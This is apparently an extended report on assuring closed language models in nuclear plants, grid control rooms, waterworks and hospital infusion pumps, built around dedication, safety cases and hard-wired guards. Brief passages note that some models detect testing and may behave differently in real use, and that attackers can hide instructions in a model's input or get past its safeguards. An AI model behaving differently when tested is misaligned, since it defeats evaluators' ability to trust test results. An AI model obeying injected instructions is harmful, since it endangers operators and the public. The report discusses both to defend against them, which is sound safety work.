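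- **Source verification:** an inspector watches the supplier make the product.
- **Performance record:** the buyer examines how the product has done in earlier use.

EPRI sorts critical characteristics into three types. Physical characteristics include size and version number, performance characteristics include accuracy and response time, and dependability covers the quality of the design and how the supplier handles changes and faults. Tests alone usually cannot establish dependability, so evaluating a digital product typically takes several methods. Source verification is of little use for software that has already been written.

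Dedication checks do not improve the product, and EPRI warns that a product with a critical shortcoming may be impossible to dedicate at any cost. In EPRI's experience, most problems with digital equipment came from treating devices as "black boxes".

### A level indicator that starts a pump

One of EPRI's examples is a digital indicator that shows the water level in a reactor building's sump. When the level reaches a set point, the indicator closes an electrical contact, which starts a pump. If it doesn't, radioactive water could spill.

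| Critical characteristic | How the utility verifies it |
|---|---|
| Model, software version, dimensions | Inspects each unit on delivery |
| Accurate display; contact closes at the right level and in time | Tests every unit and reviews the supplier's certificates |
| Resistance to interference, earthquakes and heat | Has an outside laboratory test a sample |
| Visible warning if the signal or power fails | Tests on delivery |
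| Quality of the design and software | Surveys the supplier, analyses possible failures and reviews past use |
| Control of versions and reporting of faults | Surveys the supplier |

A simpler meter from the same product line only displays a value and needs no survey. The utility can test that single function thoroughly, and thousands of units have worked for years in other industries. The pump contact adds an automatic action with safety consequences, so the utility sends a team to examine the supplier's software and working practices.

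In another of EPRI's illustrations, a utility wants programmable controllers for the system that starts emergency cooling. It considers a model it already uses elsewhere in the plant, but rejects it. The supplier provides too little design information. It also installs its latest software whenever it repairs a unit and will not describe the changes in enough detail, because the nuclear market is too small to justify special arrangements. The utility turns to a second supplier, which opens its files in return for payment and a confidentiality agreement. That supplier also installs the latest software during repairs, but it reports every change. Operators can still start each emergency function with switches that bypass the controllers.

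### The critical characteristics of a language model

Suppose a plant operator wants to use a language model to read maintenance logs and choose one of five fault codes, and a safety function depends on the choice. The model's critical characteristics would be much like the indicator's, but several would be far harder to verify.

| Critical characteristic | Tests | Supplier survey | Source verification | Performance record |
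|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the weights, settings and serving software | Yes, if the plant runs its own copy | Needed if the supplier runs the model | Little use | No |
| Valid code within the time limit | Yes, with ordinary code enforcing both | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Correct code for ordinary logs | Up to a measured error rate | Little use | No | Only from similar logs with checked answers |
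| Safe answer to unusual or hostile logs | Only for the logs tried | Helps, if the supplier shares its own test results | No | Weak, because users miss many errors |
| Quality of the training data and process | No | Yes, if the supplier opens its records | Only for future training | Indirect evidence at best |
| Notice of changes and known errors | No | Yes, with a contract | No | Shows only how the supplier behaved before |

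A survey would help most, but it is also what a closed supplier is least likely to allow. Even full access would not settle the fourth row. An inspector could check the data and settings of a training run, but nobody knows which data and settings guarantee a correct answer to an unusual maintenance log. Welding is different because an inspector can check whether the welder follows a procedure known to produce sound joints.

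Part 21 excludes products from dedication if they have a critical characteristic that nobody can verify, which may rule out dedicating the model at all. If safety depends on how the model handles logs unlike any in the tests, that behaviour is a critical characteristic, and the plant has no accepted way to verify it. Updated EPRI guidance described by the NRC recommends analysing failure modes when design information is incomplete, but engineers cannot list a language model's failure modes with much confidence.

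The plant can avoid the difficulty by redesigning the system to depend less on the model. EPRI notes that when engineers add an external device to catch silent failures, some of the requirements move to that device. Similarly, if a simple pressure switch starts the pump regardless of the model's output, the plant has to dedicate the switch but not the model, provided the model cannot affect the safety function.

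"Reasonable assurance" is also more flexible than aviation's numerical targets because it leaves room for engineering judgement. EPRI still wants enough documentation for another qualified engineer to reach the same conclusion. A test of 3,000 logs would meet that standard for a claim about ordinary logs, but a general impression that the model is capable would not.

An outside certificate could reduce the work of surveying a supplier. In 2022 an NRC advisory committee discussed guidance on using certificates under the industrial standard IEC 61508 to support dedication. AI suppliers might be more willing to open their files to one certifier than to hundreds of customers. But no suitable standard for learned models is ready, and a certifier would need one first.

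### Document search at Diablo Canyon

The best-known use of generative AI at a nuclear plant does not need dedication because it has no safety function. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) runs Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear plant. In late 2024, PG&E installed eight Nvidia H100 processors there for Neutron Enterprise, a search tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon. The company called this the first on-site generative AI at an American nuclear plant.

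The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) reports that, to build the tool, Atomic Canyon downloaded about 53 million pages of public NRC documents and trained models to recognise nuclear terms and acronyms. ORNL's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI* reports that the company trained the models on a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The models convert passages into numbers so that software can find text with a similar meaning, even when the wording differs. The tool also writes short summaries.

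Staff began with public regulatory documents. PG&E planned to add the plant's own procedures and reports in the third quarter of 2025. It estimated that employees spent about 15,000 hours a year searching for documents, roughly the working time of seven or eight people. The software runs without cloud access, which keeps sensitive documents on site and should also let PG&E decide when to change the model.

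Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, argues that the tool is low-risk because a worker who cannot find a document can go back to the old search methods. That works only if the worker knows something is missing, which is hard to notice. A wrong summary does not change the original document, but that helps only workers who open it. PG&E could reduce both risks by requiring staff to work from the full procedure and by keeping the existing index of procedures for each piece of equipment.

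The plant's state-appointed safety committee learned of the project from the press and, after two fact-finding visits, had no safety concerns. Lauderdale told The Markup there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant right now, but Utility Dive reported that executives at both companies thought the tool could eventually have a more direct role in operations. The committee's conclusion concerned a search tool, so it would not cover that role.

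### Trials in grid control rooms

Grid operators have used machine learning for years to forecast demand and weather. They are now considering language models for the control room, where the volume of information can overwhelm people. Kroposki (2025) points out in *Generative AI for Grid Operations* that even ordinary weather can set off large numbers of alarms. During the Texas storm of February 2021, demand reached 69 gigawatts, more than the 67 gigawatts in the extreme winter scenario.

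The uses described so far are mostly advisory. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, proposes tools that give staff real-time information and recommendations. In July 2025 California's grid operator was preparing to pilot Genie, a generative AI tool that reads power-line and equipment outage reports, which engineers had been scanning by hand. Texas RE (2026), which oversees grid reliability in the Texas region, also describes AI as supporting human decisions.

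Some of this advice is easier to check than a diagnosis. If a model recommends opening a switch, the control room can first use conventional software to calculate how doing so would change power flows and voltages. NASA's engineers did something similar when they tested Claude's route on a virtual rover.

Alarm summaries are harder, because an operator would have to read every alarm to notice that an important one was missing. A sensible design would use fixed rules to send the most serious alarms straight to the screen, and let the model summarise the rest.

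In September 2026 Utility Dive reported that New York's regulators had audited utilities' use of AI and warned of risks from "growing dependency" on it.

### Where advice becomes control

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. The document sorts these and related systems using a common industrial scale, from level 0 (sensors and motors) to level 5 (business networks). Predictive machine learning typically works at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they sometimes use data exported from the plant.

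CISA is unusually direct about going further. Because language models can invent information, they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. The agencies also recommend these measures:

- The plant sends data out to the AI system, which gets no permanent connection back into the control network.
- A person takes part in decisions that affect critical equipment.
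- The plant can return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails or performs badly.
- Operators keep practising manual skills and learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor.

The one-way flow of data is the strongest of these because it does not rely on anyone noticing a mistake. A model with no route into the control network cannot open a valve, even if an attacker has hidden instructions in its input, although its output can still lead a person to open one.

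In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) classify AI by how autonomous it is and by how much its failure could affect safety or security.

| | A person can check the output before acting on it | The system acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
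| **Failure has little direct effect on safety** | Region 1, for example a document search | Region 2, for example automatic scheduling of office work |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Region 3, for example help with designing or maintaining safety systems | Region 4, for example AI that optimises control and protection |

The examples in the bottom row come from the regulators, while those in the top row were added here as illustrations. Regions 3 and 4 differ in whether a person can verify the output in a reasonable time. If an operator has ten seconds to approve a recommendation, the system is close to region 4 in practice, even though the operator may be legally in charge.

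An AI system that only gives advice can also affect safety indirectly. In the regulators' example, an AI system analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine, which is not itself a safety system, and recommends less maintenance. No single recommendation looks dangerous, but the turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, which shuts down the reactor and puts extra demand on its safety systems. If such shutdowns rise from one every two years to two a year, and the protection system fails once in 100,000 demands, the expected number of unprotected shutdowns rises from 5 to 20 per million years of operation.

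The regulators would expect a plant using an AI adviser in its control room to identify the existing standards that apply, find the gaps and deal with the remaining risk. They suggest placing the simplest possible technology alongside the AI to stop unknown failures from causing harm. They think AI would be very hard to justify where a failure could have severe consequences that no conventional technology could prevent.

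### Which documents are binding

Most of the guidance on AI in infrastructure is voluntary.

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| 10 CFR Part 21 | Binding on American nuclear plants and their suppliers of safety equipment |
| EPRI's TR-106439 | One method that NRC staff accept; a plant may propose another |
| Joint paper of the three nuclear regulators | Neither a requirement nor official guidance |
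| CISA's principles | Voluntary |
| Grid-reliability white paper on AI | Discussion only; creates no duties |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published technical report, for information |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft, and voluntary once published unless a law or contract adopts it |

The white paper is from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which also writes the grid's binding reliability standards. According to the American Public Power Association, it examines AI in real-time operations as power systems grow more complex. Grid companies that adopt AI still have to meet the existing standards, as nuclear plants do.

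The two ISO/IEC documents concern functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The second of these is the most promising for a language model, for the same reasons as in aircraft.

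TS 22440 covers the same three arrangements, according to the British standards body BSI, and its first part is to contain requirements that certifiers could eventually use to assess AI products. The third part, on examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed its comment period in April 2026.

The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, with some gaps in guidance. The FAA takes a similar view of its own rules. The Markup reports that a study for the NRC that month found no practical AI standards elsewhere that could fill the gaps in the NRC's guidance.

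### How infrastructure differs from aviation

Infrastructure owners keep equipment even longer than airlines do. Nuclear plants can run for 60 years or more, and their owners may have to maintain a controller long after its maker stops supporting it. EPRI advises utilities to arrange access to the design information in case the supplier drops the product. A utility using a language model would need a stored copy of the model and hardware that can still run it.

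Many operators are also small. One aircraft manufacturer can do the safety work for hundreds of airlines, but the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve a few thousand people or fewer. A town with two technicians cannot survey an AI supplier or build a test plant. It may also get AI without choosing to, since some industrial devices now have it built in. CISA tells operators to demand details of these AI features, the ability to switch them off, and notice when the supplier learns that the AI can give improper advice. But EPRI's imagined utility could not get comparable terms from its first supplier, and a small town has less bargaining power than a nuclear utility. Regulators could help by requiring suppliers to meet these demands for every customer.

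Infrastructure has the large advantage that engineers can often protect it with simple hardware that works whatever the AI does, such as a relief valve, a float switch that stops a pump, or a relay that disconnects an overloaded line. These devices do the job of the runtime monitors used in aircraft, but the safe response is frequently just to stop, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying.

Suppose a waterworks treats 1,000 cubic metres an hour and wants to keep added chlorine below 4 milligrams per litre. It could install a dosing pump that physically cannot deliver more than 3 kilograms an hour. Even if an AI controller ran the pump at full speed, the dose would be 3 milligrams per litre.

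However, this protection depends on the flow of water. If the flow fell to 500 cubic metres an hour, the same pump could deliver 6 milligrams per litre. The waterworks therefore also needs a switch that cuts power to the pump when the flow drops below 750 cubic metres an hour, where the dose could reach 4 milligrams per litre. Neither device prevents too low a dose, which can let dangerous bacteria through, so the waterworks also needs a separate chlorine sensor with an alarm, and somebody who can respond.

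Such protection has to be independent of the AI. If the controller can change the protection's cut-off point over the network, or if both rely on the same flow meter, one fault can defeat both. The operator must also resist advice to bypass protection that keeps stopping the plant.

Shutting a system down isn't always safe, either. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, and cutting off a city's electricity during a winter storm can kill people. Hard-wired protection can stop the immediate danger in these systems, but they still need backup equipment and people trained to run them without the AI.

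## Building a safety case around a closed general-purpose model

When no device such as a relief valve or float switch can make a model's mistakes harmless, the integrator has to argue that the model, its checks and the people around it are safe enough together. This argument usually takes the form of a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and its offshore oil industry and railways followed after their own disasters. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that regulators began to set goals and let companies show how they met them, because detailed rules can lag behind a fast-changing industry.

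This flexibility helps the buyer of a closed model, who may be able to replace missing records with other evidence. But a safety case can also become paperwork that does little for safety. The review into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted this danger. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics find little robust evidence that regulating through safety cases works.

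### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "upstream" work on the model itself from "downstream" work on a system in the setting where it is used. AI suppliers mostly work upstream, for example by testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. An integrator works downstream, starting from a hazard, such as a wrong dose from a syringe pump, and tracing what could cause it.

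Upstream test results are hard to use downstream. In some upstream tests, attackers get past a model's safeguards in tens of per cent of attempts, while a safety engineer may need fewer than one unsafe failure in a million operations. McDermid and colleagues point out that the importance of this gap depends on how the model is used. The gap matters less, for example, if outsiders can't write the model's input.

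They would like suppliers to tell integrators about "deviation classes", general ways a model goes wrong, such as performing worse on inputs unlike its training data. The integrator would then work out how each class could affect its own system. One way to do this is HAZOP, a method from the process industries in which engineers use guide words to think of possible failures. The table applies four guide words to a language model that reads doctors' written orders and sets hospital infusion pumps.

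| Guide word | What could go wrong | Would a limit on the dose catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The model produces no setting | No, but the nurse can see that the pump has none |
| Commission | The model sets a pump for an order that the doctor has cancelled | No |
| Too much | The model reads 5 ml an hour as 50 | Yes, if 50 is above the limit for that drug |
| Other than | The model applies the right number to the wrong drug | Only if the number is outside that drug's limits |

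McDermid and colleagues call the idea of deviation classes speculative, because engineers can describe a deviation only if they know what the output should have been. A pump setting has a correct value, so the method should work better for pump settings than for a general chatbot.

### The BIG Argument

BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The York group's template links four arguments:

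- **Ethics:** the people affected share the benefits and risks fairly, and the system does not unduly limit their choices.
- **System safety:** the whole system stays safe both inside and outside its intended conditions, with the help of checks, backups and human oversight.
- **Purpose-specific model:** a model trained or adapted for one job meets requirements that engineers derived from the hazards.
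- **General-purpose model:** the model's broad abilities cannot cause unacceptable outcomes, or controls reduce the risk enough.

An integrator can write most of the first two arguments itself. The third is harder with a closed model. Habli and colleagues describe a learned system that recommended drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 35% of cases it recommended a sudden large change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, whereas clinicians had made such changes in 3% of the same cases. The developers changed the training to penalise sudden changes, and the rate fell to 8%. The buyer of a closed model could have found this fault by testing, but could not have retrained the model this way. It would have had to block the sudden changes or persuade the supplier to act.

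The fourth argument depends mainly on the supplier. Published templates for it focus on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so even a convincing argument based on them would give little evidence of whether a model reads "5 ml" correctly.

*What's Your Context* (2025) extends the BIG Argument to companies that integrate closed general-purpose models into safety-critical systems. Feakins, Habli and Morgan warn in it that the development of such models can be too complex for assurance methods designed around one context of use. The extension restates open problems as upstream and downstream matters for the integrator to consider, so it helps more with finding gaps in a safety case than with filling them.

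In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the safety cases that AI developers have begun to sketch. They object that developers often call a model safe to release because testers found nothing wrong with it at the end of development. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and a bird-strike test is only one step in showing this. The three researchers want evidence from a system's whole life, from early design to retirement. For a closed model, the supplier holds much of that evidence.

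### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, is stricter about the reasoning. A case consists of claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. If the lower claims in a step are true, the claim above them must also be true. Anyone can attach a "defeater", a recorded doubt about any part of the case. Before the case is finished, its authors must refute each defeater or accept it as a residual risk. The case as a whole meets the standard if nobody can think of new information that would change its conclusion.

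Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what someone measured from what the integrator wants to know. Suppose the measured claim is that a model made 10 serious errors on 10,000 test orders. The useful claim is that it will make about one serious error per 1,000 orders next year. To infer the second from the first, the integrator also has to show that the test orders resemble next year's, that the answer key was right and that the model will not change, and a defeater can be attached to each of these points.

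Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving cars, objects that arguments about complex systems in an open world always have gaps. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) replies that people writing a safety case can record what they do not know, then monitor it or accept the risk. This is a fair answer, but with a closed model the list of unknowns could become too long for anyone to sign responsibly.

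A safety case can be useful before it is complete. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an incomplete one for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The decision at that stage is whether to fund more work, so the case is only an argument that the agent could be shown to be safe once the planned controls and evidence exist. An integrator could write a similar case before it signs a contract with a supplier, while it can still ask for records.

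The York template sets out what a safety case should cover, and Assurance 2.0 sets out how rigorous each step must be, so they are compatible. They differ most in how much they require from the supplier.

| | BIG Argument | Assurance 2.0, as Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Evidence about the model's abilities, weaknesses and safeguards | Interfaces that let integrators attach checks; any evidence about the model is a bonus |
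| Integrator | Hazards, requirements, system design, human factors and fairness | A gap-free argument, refuted or accepted doubts, and trusted guards around the model |
| If the supplier refuses | Part of the argument stays undeveloped | The case can still succeed if the guards are good enough |

Bloomfield and Rushby compare their approach to earlier engineering methods for commercial software of uncertain origin. They prefer to give the model itself little or no credit. This is the more practical starting point for a closed model, but it depends on finding a guard that can detect dangerous outputs.

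### What suppliers disclose now

The main public document about a new model is usually its system card, in which the supplier reports tests and known weaknesses. OpenAI's system card for o1, for example, rated the model's risk in areas such as cybersecurity and persuasion. System cards help with the upstream argument but rarely give an error rate for a job as narrow as reading drug orders.

Some suppliers let customers pin a version, which means requesting a dated release by name instead of whichever is newest. Pinning prevents a silent switch to a new model, but it does not necessarily freeze the serving software, which caused the faults in Claude's answers in 2025.

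Suppliers also announce when they will withdraw a model. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before withdrawing a public model, which is little time to repeat a hospital trial and obtain approval for a replacement. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This could help investigators study an old accident, but it does not oblige Anthropic to keep serving the model to a hospital.

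The EU AI Act creates legal duties towards companies that build on a model. Veale and Quintais (2026), in *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, note that legislators added these provisions while the Act was already going through the legislative process. They apply in stages:

| Date | What changed or will change |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Suppliers of new general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that build on them |
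| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce the duty, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The duty also covers models that were on the market before August 2025 |

Annex XII of the EU AI Act lists what a model's supplier must document for companies that build on the model, including its intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, the form and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The supplier may protect trade secrets, and most open-source models are exempt. This documentation would help an integrator describe the model to EASA, but the list doesn't include error rates for particular tasks or a running list of known faults like a chip maker's errata.

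The duties are also weaker once a product is in use. The think tank CERRE (2025) points to a possible gap when a serious incident involves a model that the Act does not class as a systemic risk, or a use that it does not class as high-risk. The supplier then has only limited obligations to help reduce the danger. An integrator should therefore require that help in its contract with the supplier.

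### A file that only the regulator sees

The FDA can review information that a supplier will not share with its customers. The supplier sends the agency a confidential "master file" about a component or process and authorises a device maker to refer to it. The FDA consults the file when it reviews the maker's device, but the maker never sees it. The FDA does not approve master files on their own and judges the information only in connection with a particular device.

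An AI supplier could use such a file to describe its training data, failed tests and procedures for changing the model. One file could support many devices, making the work more worthwhile for a supplier that expects little money from any single customer. The supplier would also no longer have to fear that a customer might pass its secrets to a competitor.

The device maker would still need to know the model's limits to design around them. A good arrangement would therefore add an open data sheet that lists known errors and conditions of use and gives notice of changes. Otherwise the regulator might know that the model confuses two units of measurement while the engineers designing the dose check do not.

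The regulator also needs staff who can judge the file. McDermid and colleagues argue that single-sector regulators lack the powers and capacity to consider AI risks outside their field, and suggest that national AI regulators advise them. A national AI regulator could examine a model once and share its findings with the regulators of medicine, aviation and shipping.

### Why a good test score may not last

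A score on a public benchmark may partly reflect memorisation, because the questions may have been in the training data. The benchmark may also differ from the work the model will do. A model can pass a medical exam written in full sentences and still misread a ward's abbreviations. Some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently in ordinary use.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that typical AI benchmarks are not statistically valid tests of reliability. To measure reliability, testers must choose cases at random from real use, have a correct answer for each, and run enough of them. Suppose a model misreads 1 in 2,000 orders for adults and 1 in 50 for children, and 2% of a hospital's orders are for children. A test with only adult orders would give an error rate of 0.05%. The true rate would be 0.98 × 0.05% + 0.02 × 2%, or about 0.09%, and nearly half the errors would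 affect children.

A single accuracy score also doesn't show how often a model guesses wrongly instead of declining and leaving the question to a person. Suppose one model reads 98% of orders correctly, guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest and declines the others. It gets 1.2% of all orders wrong. Another reads 95% correctly but guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, so it gets 0.2% of all orders wrong and passes 4.8% to a nurse. The second is safer for setting pumps, because a nurse can deal with an order that the model declines. The integrator should measure guessing on its own orders, since a model that declines history questions it can't answer may still guess at bad handwriting.

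### A worked example: the infusion pump

All the figures in this example are invented. A group of hospitals uses a closed language model to turn a million written orders a year into pump settings. The model makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 orders. Ordinary code compares each setting with the limits for the drug and stops 95% of the serious errors. A nurse checks the setting before starting the pump and catches 80% of the rest.

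1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 10 serious errors a year

The 80% may come from a study of nurses checking all kinds of wrong settings. But the limit check has already removed the obvious errors, such as a dose ten times too high. The 50 errors that get past it are all within the limits and may look reasonable. If nurses catch only 30% of these, 35 reach patients.

| Change to the assumptions | Serious errors reaching patients each year |
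|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| The model makes 2 serious errors per 1,000 orders | 20 |
| The limit check catches 90% | 20 |
| Nurses catch 30% of the remaining errors | 35 |

The nurses' figure most needs evidence. The hospitals can measure the first two figures by running the model on old orders and having pharmacists check the results, but the nurses' figure depends on which errors they see. Suppose nurses catch 95% of the 950 absurd errors and 30% of the 50 plausible ones. In a trial without the limit check, they would catch about 918 of 1,000, or 92%. That result would be accurate for the trial but badly misleading about the errors nurses will face in practice.

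The hospitals could instead plant 200 plausible errors in a simulated ward. If nurses caught 160, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would be about 74% to 85%, which corresponds to 8 to 13 serious errors a year. Even this range may be too optimistic, because a plausible error would appear only once in 20,000 orders in real use, and a nurse who handles 4,000 orders a year would see one about every five years. Clinicians in experiments accept much of the wrong advice they see, and going years without seeing an error is unlikely to make them more watchful.

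A new version of the model that makes fewer serious errors might not protect patients any better. Suppose it makes only 500 a year, but the errors it eliminates are all absurd settings that the limit check would have caught anyway. The same 50 plausible errors pass the check, and 35 still reach patients. The hospitals therefore need to count plausible errors separately whenever they test a new version.

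In Assurance 2.0, "the remaining errors look plausible" is a defeater of the claim that nurses catch 80% of errors. The hospitals could try to refute it with the simulated ward, but changing the design may be easier. If nine in ten orders come from an electronic form with separate boxes for drug, dose and rate, ordinary code can convert them exactly. The model would then handle only the other 100,000 orders, and even if nurses caught only the pessimistic 30% of errors, the expected number of serious errors from the model would fall to 3.5 a year.

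The hospitals also have to consider how nurses work in practice. Habli and colleagues describe a study of infusions in intensive care, where nurses are supposed to have a written prescription before starting one. In an emergency, a doctor may tell the nurse to start and write the order later. A pump that only ran with a written order would enforce the rule but delay urgent treatment. The pump therefore needs a manual mode, and the safety case has to cover errors made in that mode too.

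Whether 10 or 35 errors a year is acceptable depends partly on how many occur when nurses set the pumps by hand. If that number is 100, the model may be a large improvement. The safety case should state this comparison and limit its claim to the conditions it was based on: this version of the model, these drugs, these wards and a nurse who has time to check. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classes such claims as constrained, because the system is safe only under those conditions.

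### The case against critical uses

Some safety researchers doubt that any such argument can yet support a use in which a mistake could kill. In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, Rob Alexander of York (2026) discusses examples much like the pump. He writes that using generative AI to control medical treatment or to steer a car from spoken instructions could be "extremely dangerous" because engineers have almost none of the guarantees they normally rely on. He wants laboratory research, common standards and specialised methods of safety analysis before such uses, and expects this to take a long time.

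*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on the use of AI in policing, questions whether a general-purpose model's accuracy can be measured. A narrow AI tool has a fixed task, so its accuracy can be calculated, but there is no settled standard of correctness for a general-purpose model's open-ended answers. The paper also argues that such models weaken human oversight by taking over analysis that people used to do, and it finds no adequate remedy so far.

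Bloomfield and Rushby share much of this doubt. They roughly associate weak assurance with one failure in a thousand, modest with one in a million and strong with one in a billion. They consider strong assurance of the AI component itself infeasible in most current applications. The pump's 10 errors per million orders falls between weak and modest, and that rate depends on a figure for the nurses that could be wrong by a factor of three or more.

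The objection about correctness is weaker for a narrow use such as the pump, because each order has one right setting and the hospitals can count errors. Finding rare errors still takes a great many tests.

Bloomfield and Rushby themselves respond by basing the assurance on the guards. If the pump delivers a nutrient solution with a wide safety margin, a simple dose limit could be enough. A simple limit fails for a drug whose safe dose for one patient would kill another, because the guard would need the right dose for each patient. Alexander similarly recommends building a wider system around the model to compensate for its errors. He warns that this can take as much effort as developing custom software, and that a use that worked in a prototype may prove unviable.

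Another possibility is to start with limited use and expand it as evidence accumulates, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping when applied to conventional systems. An aircraft type may need assurance for a billion hours over its lifetime, but perhaps only 100,000 in its first year, when few are flying. If assessors are already 95% confident that the software has no faults, about 10,000 failure-free hours of testing can support that first year, and experience from that year can then support the next. Koopman objects that bootstrapping exposes early users to more risk when it rests on testing and experience alone. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that it needs justified confidence at the start, which nobody can yet have in a closed language model.

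Hospitals could still introduce the pump in stages if something other than the model kept patients safe in the meantime. They could first run the model with its answers hidden from the nurses, as in the maintenance trial suggested earlier, and count its plausible errors. This record would show how often the model had been wrong, but not how well nurses would notice its mistakes if they later stopped setting the pumps themselves and only approved its answers.
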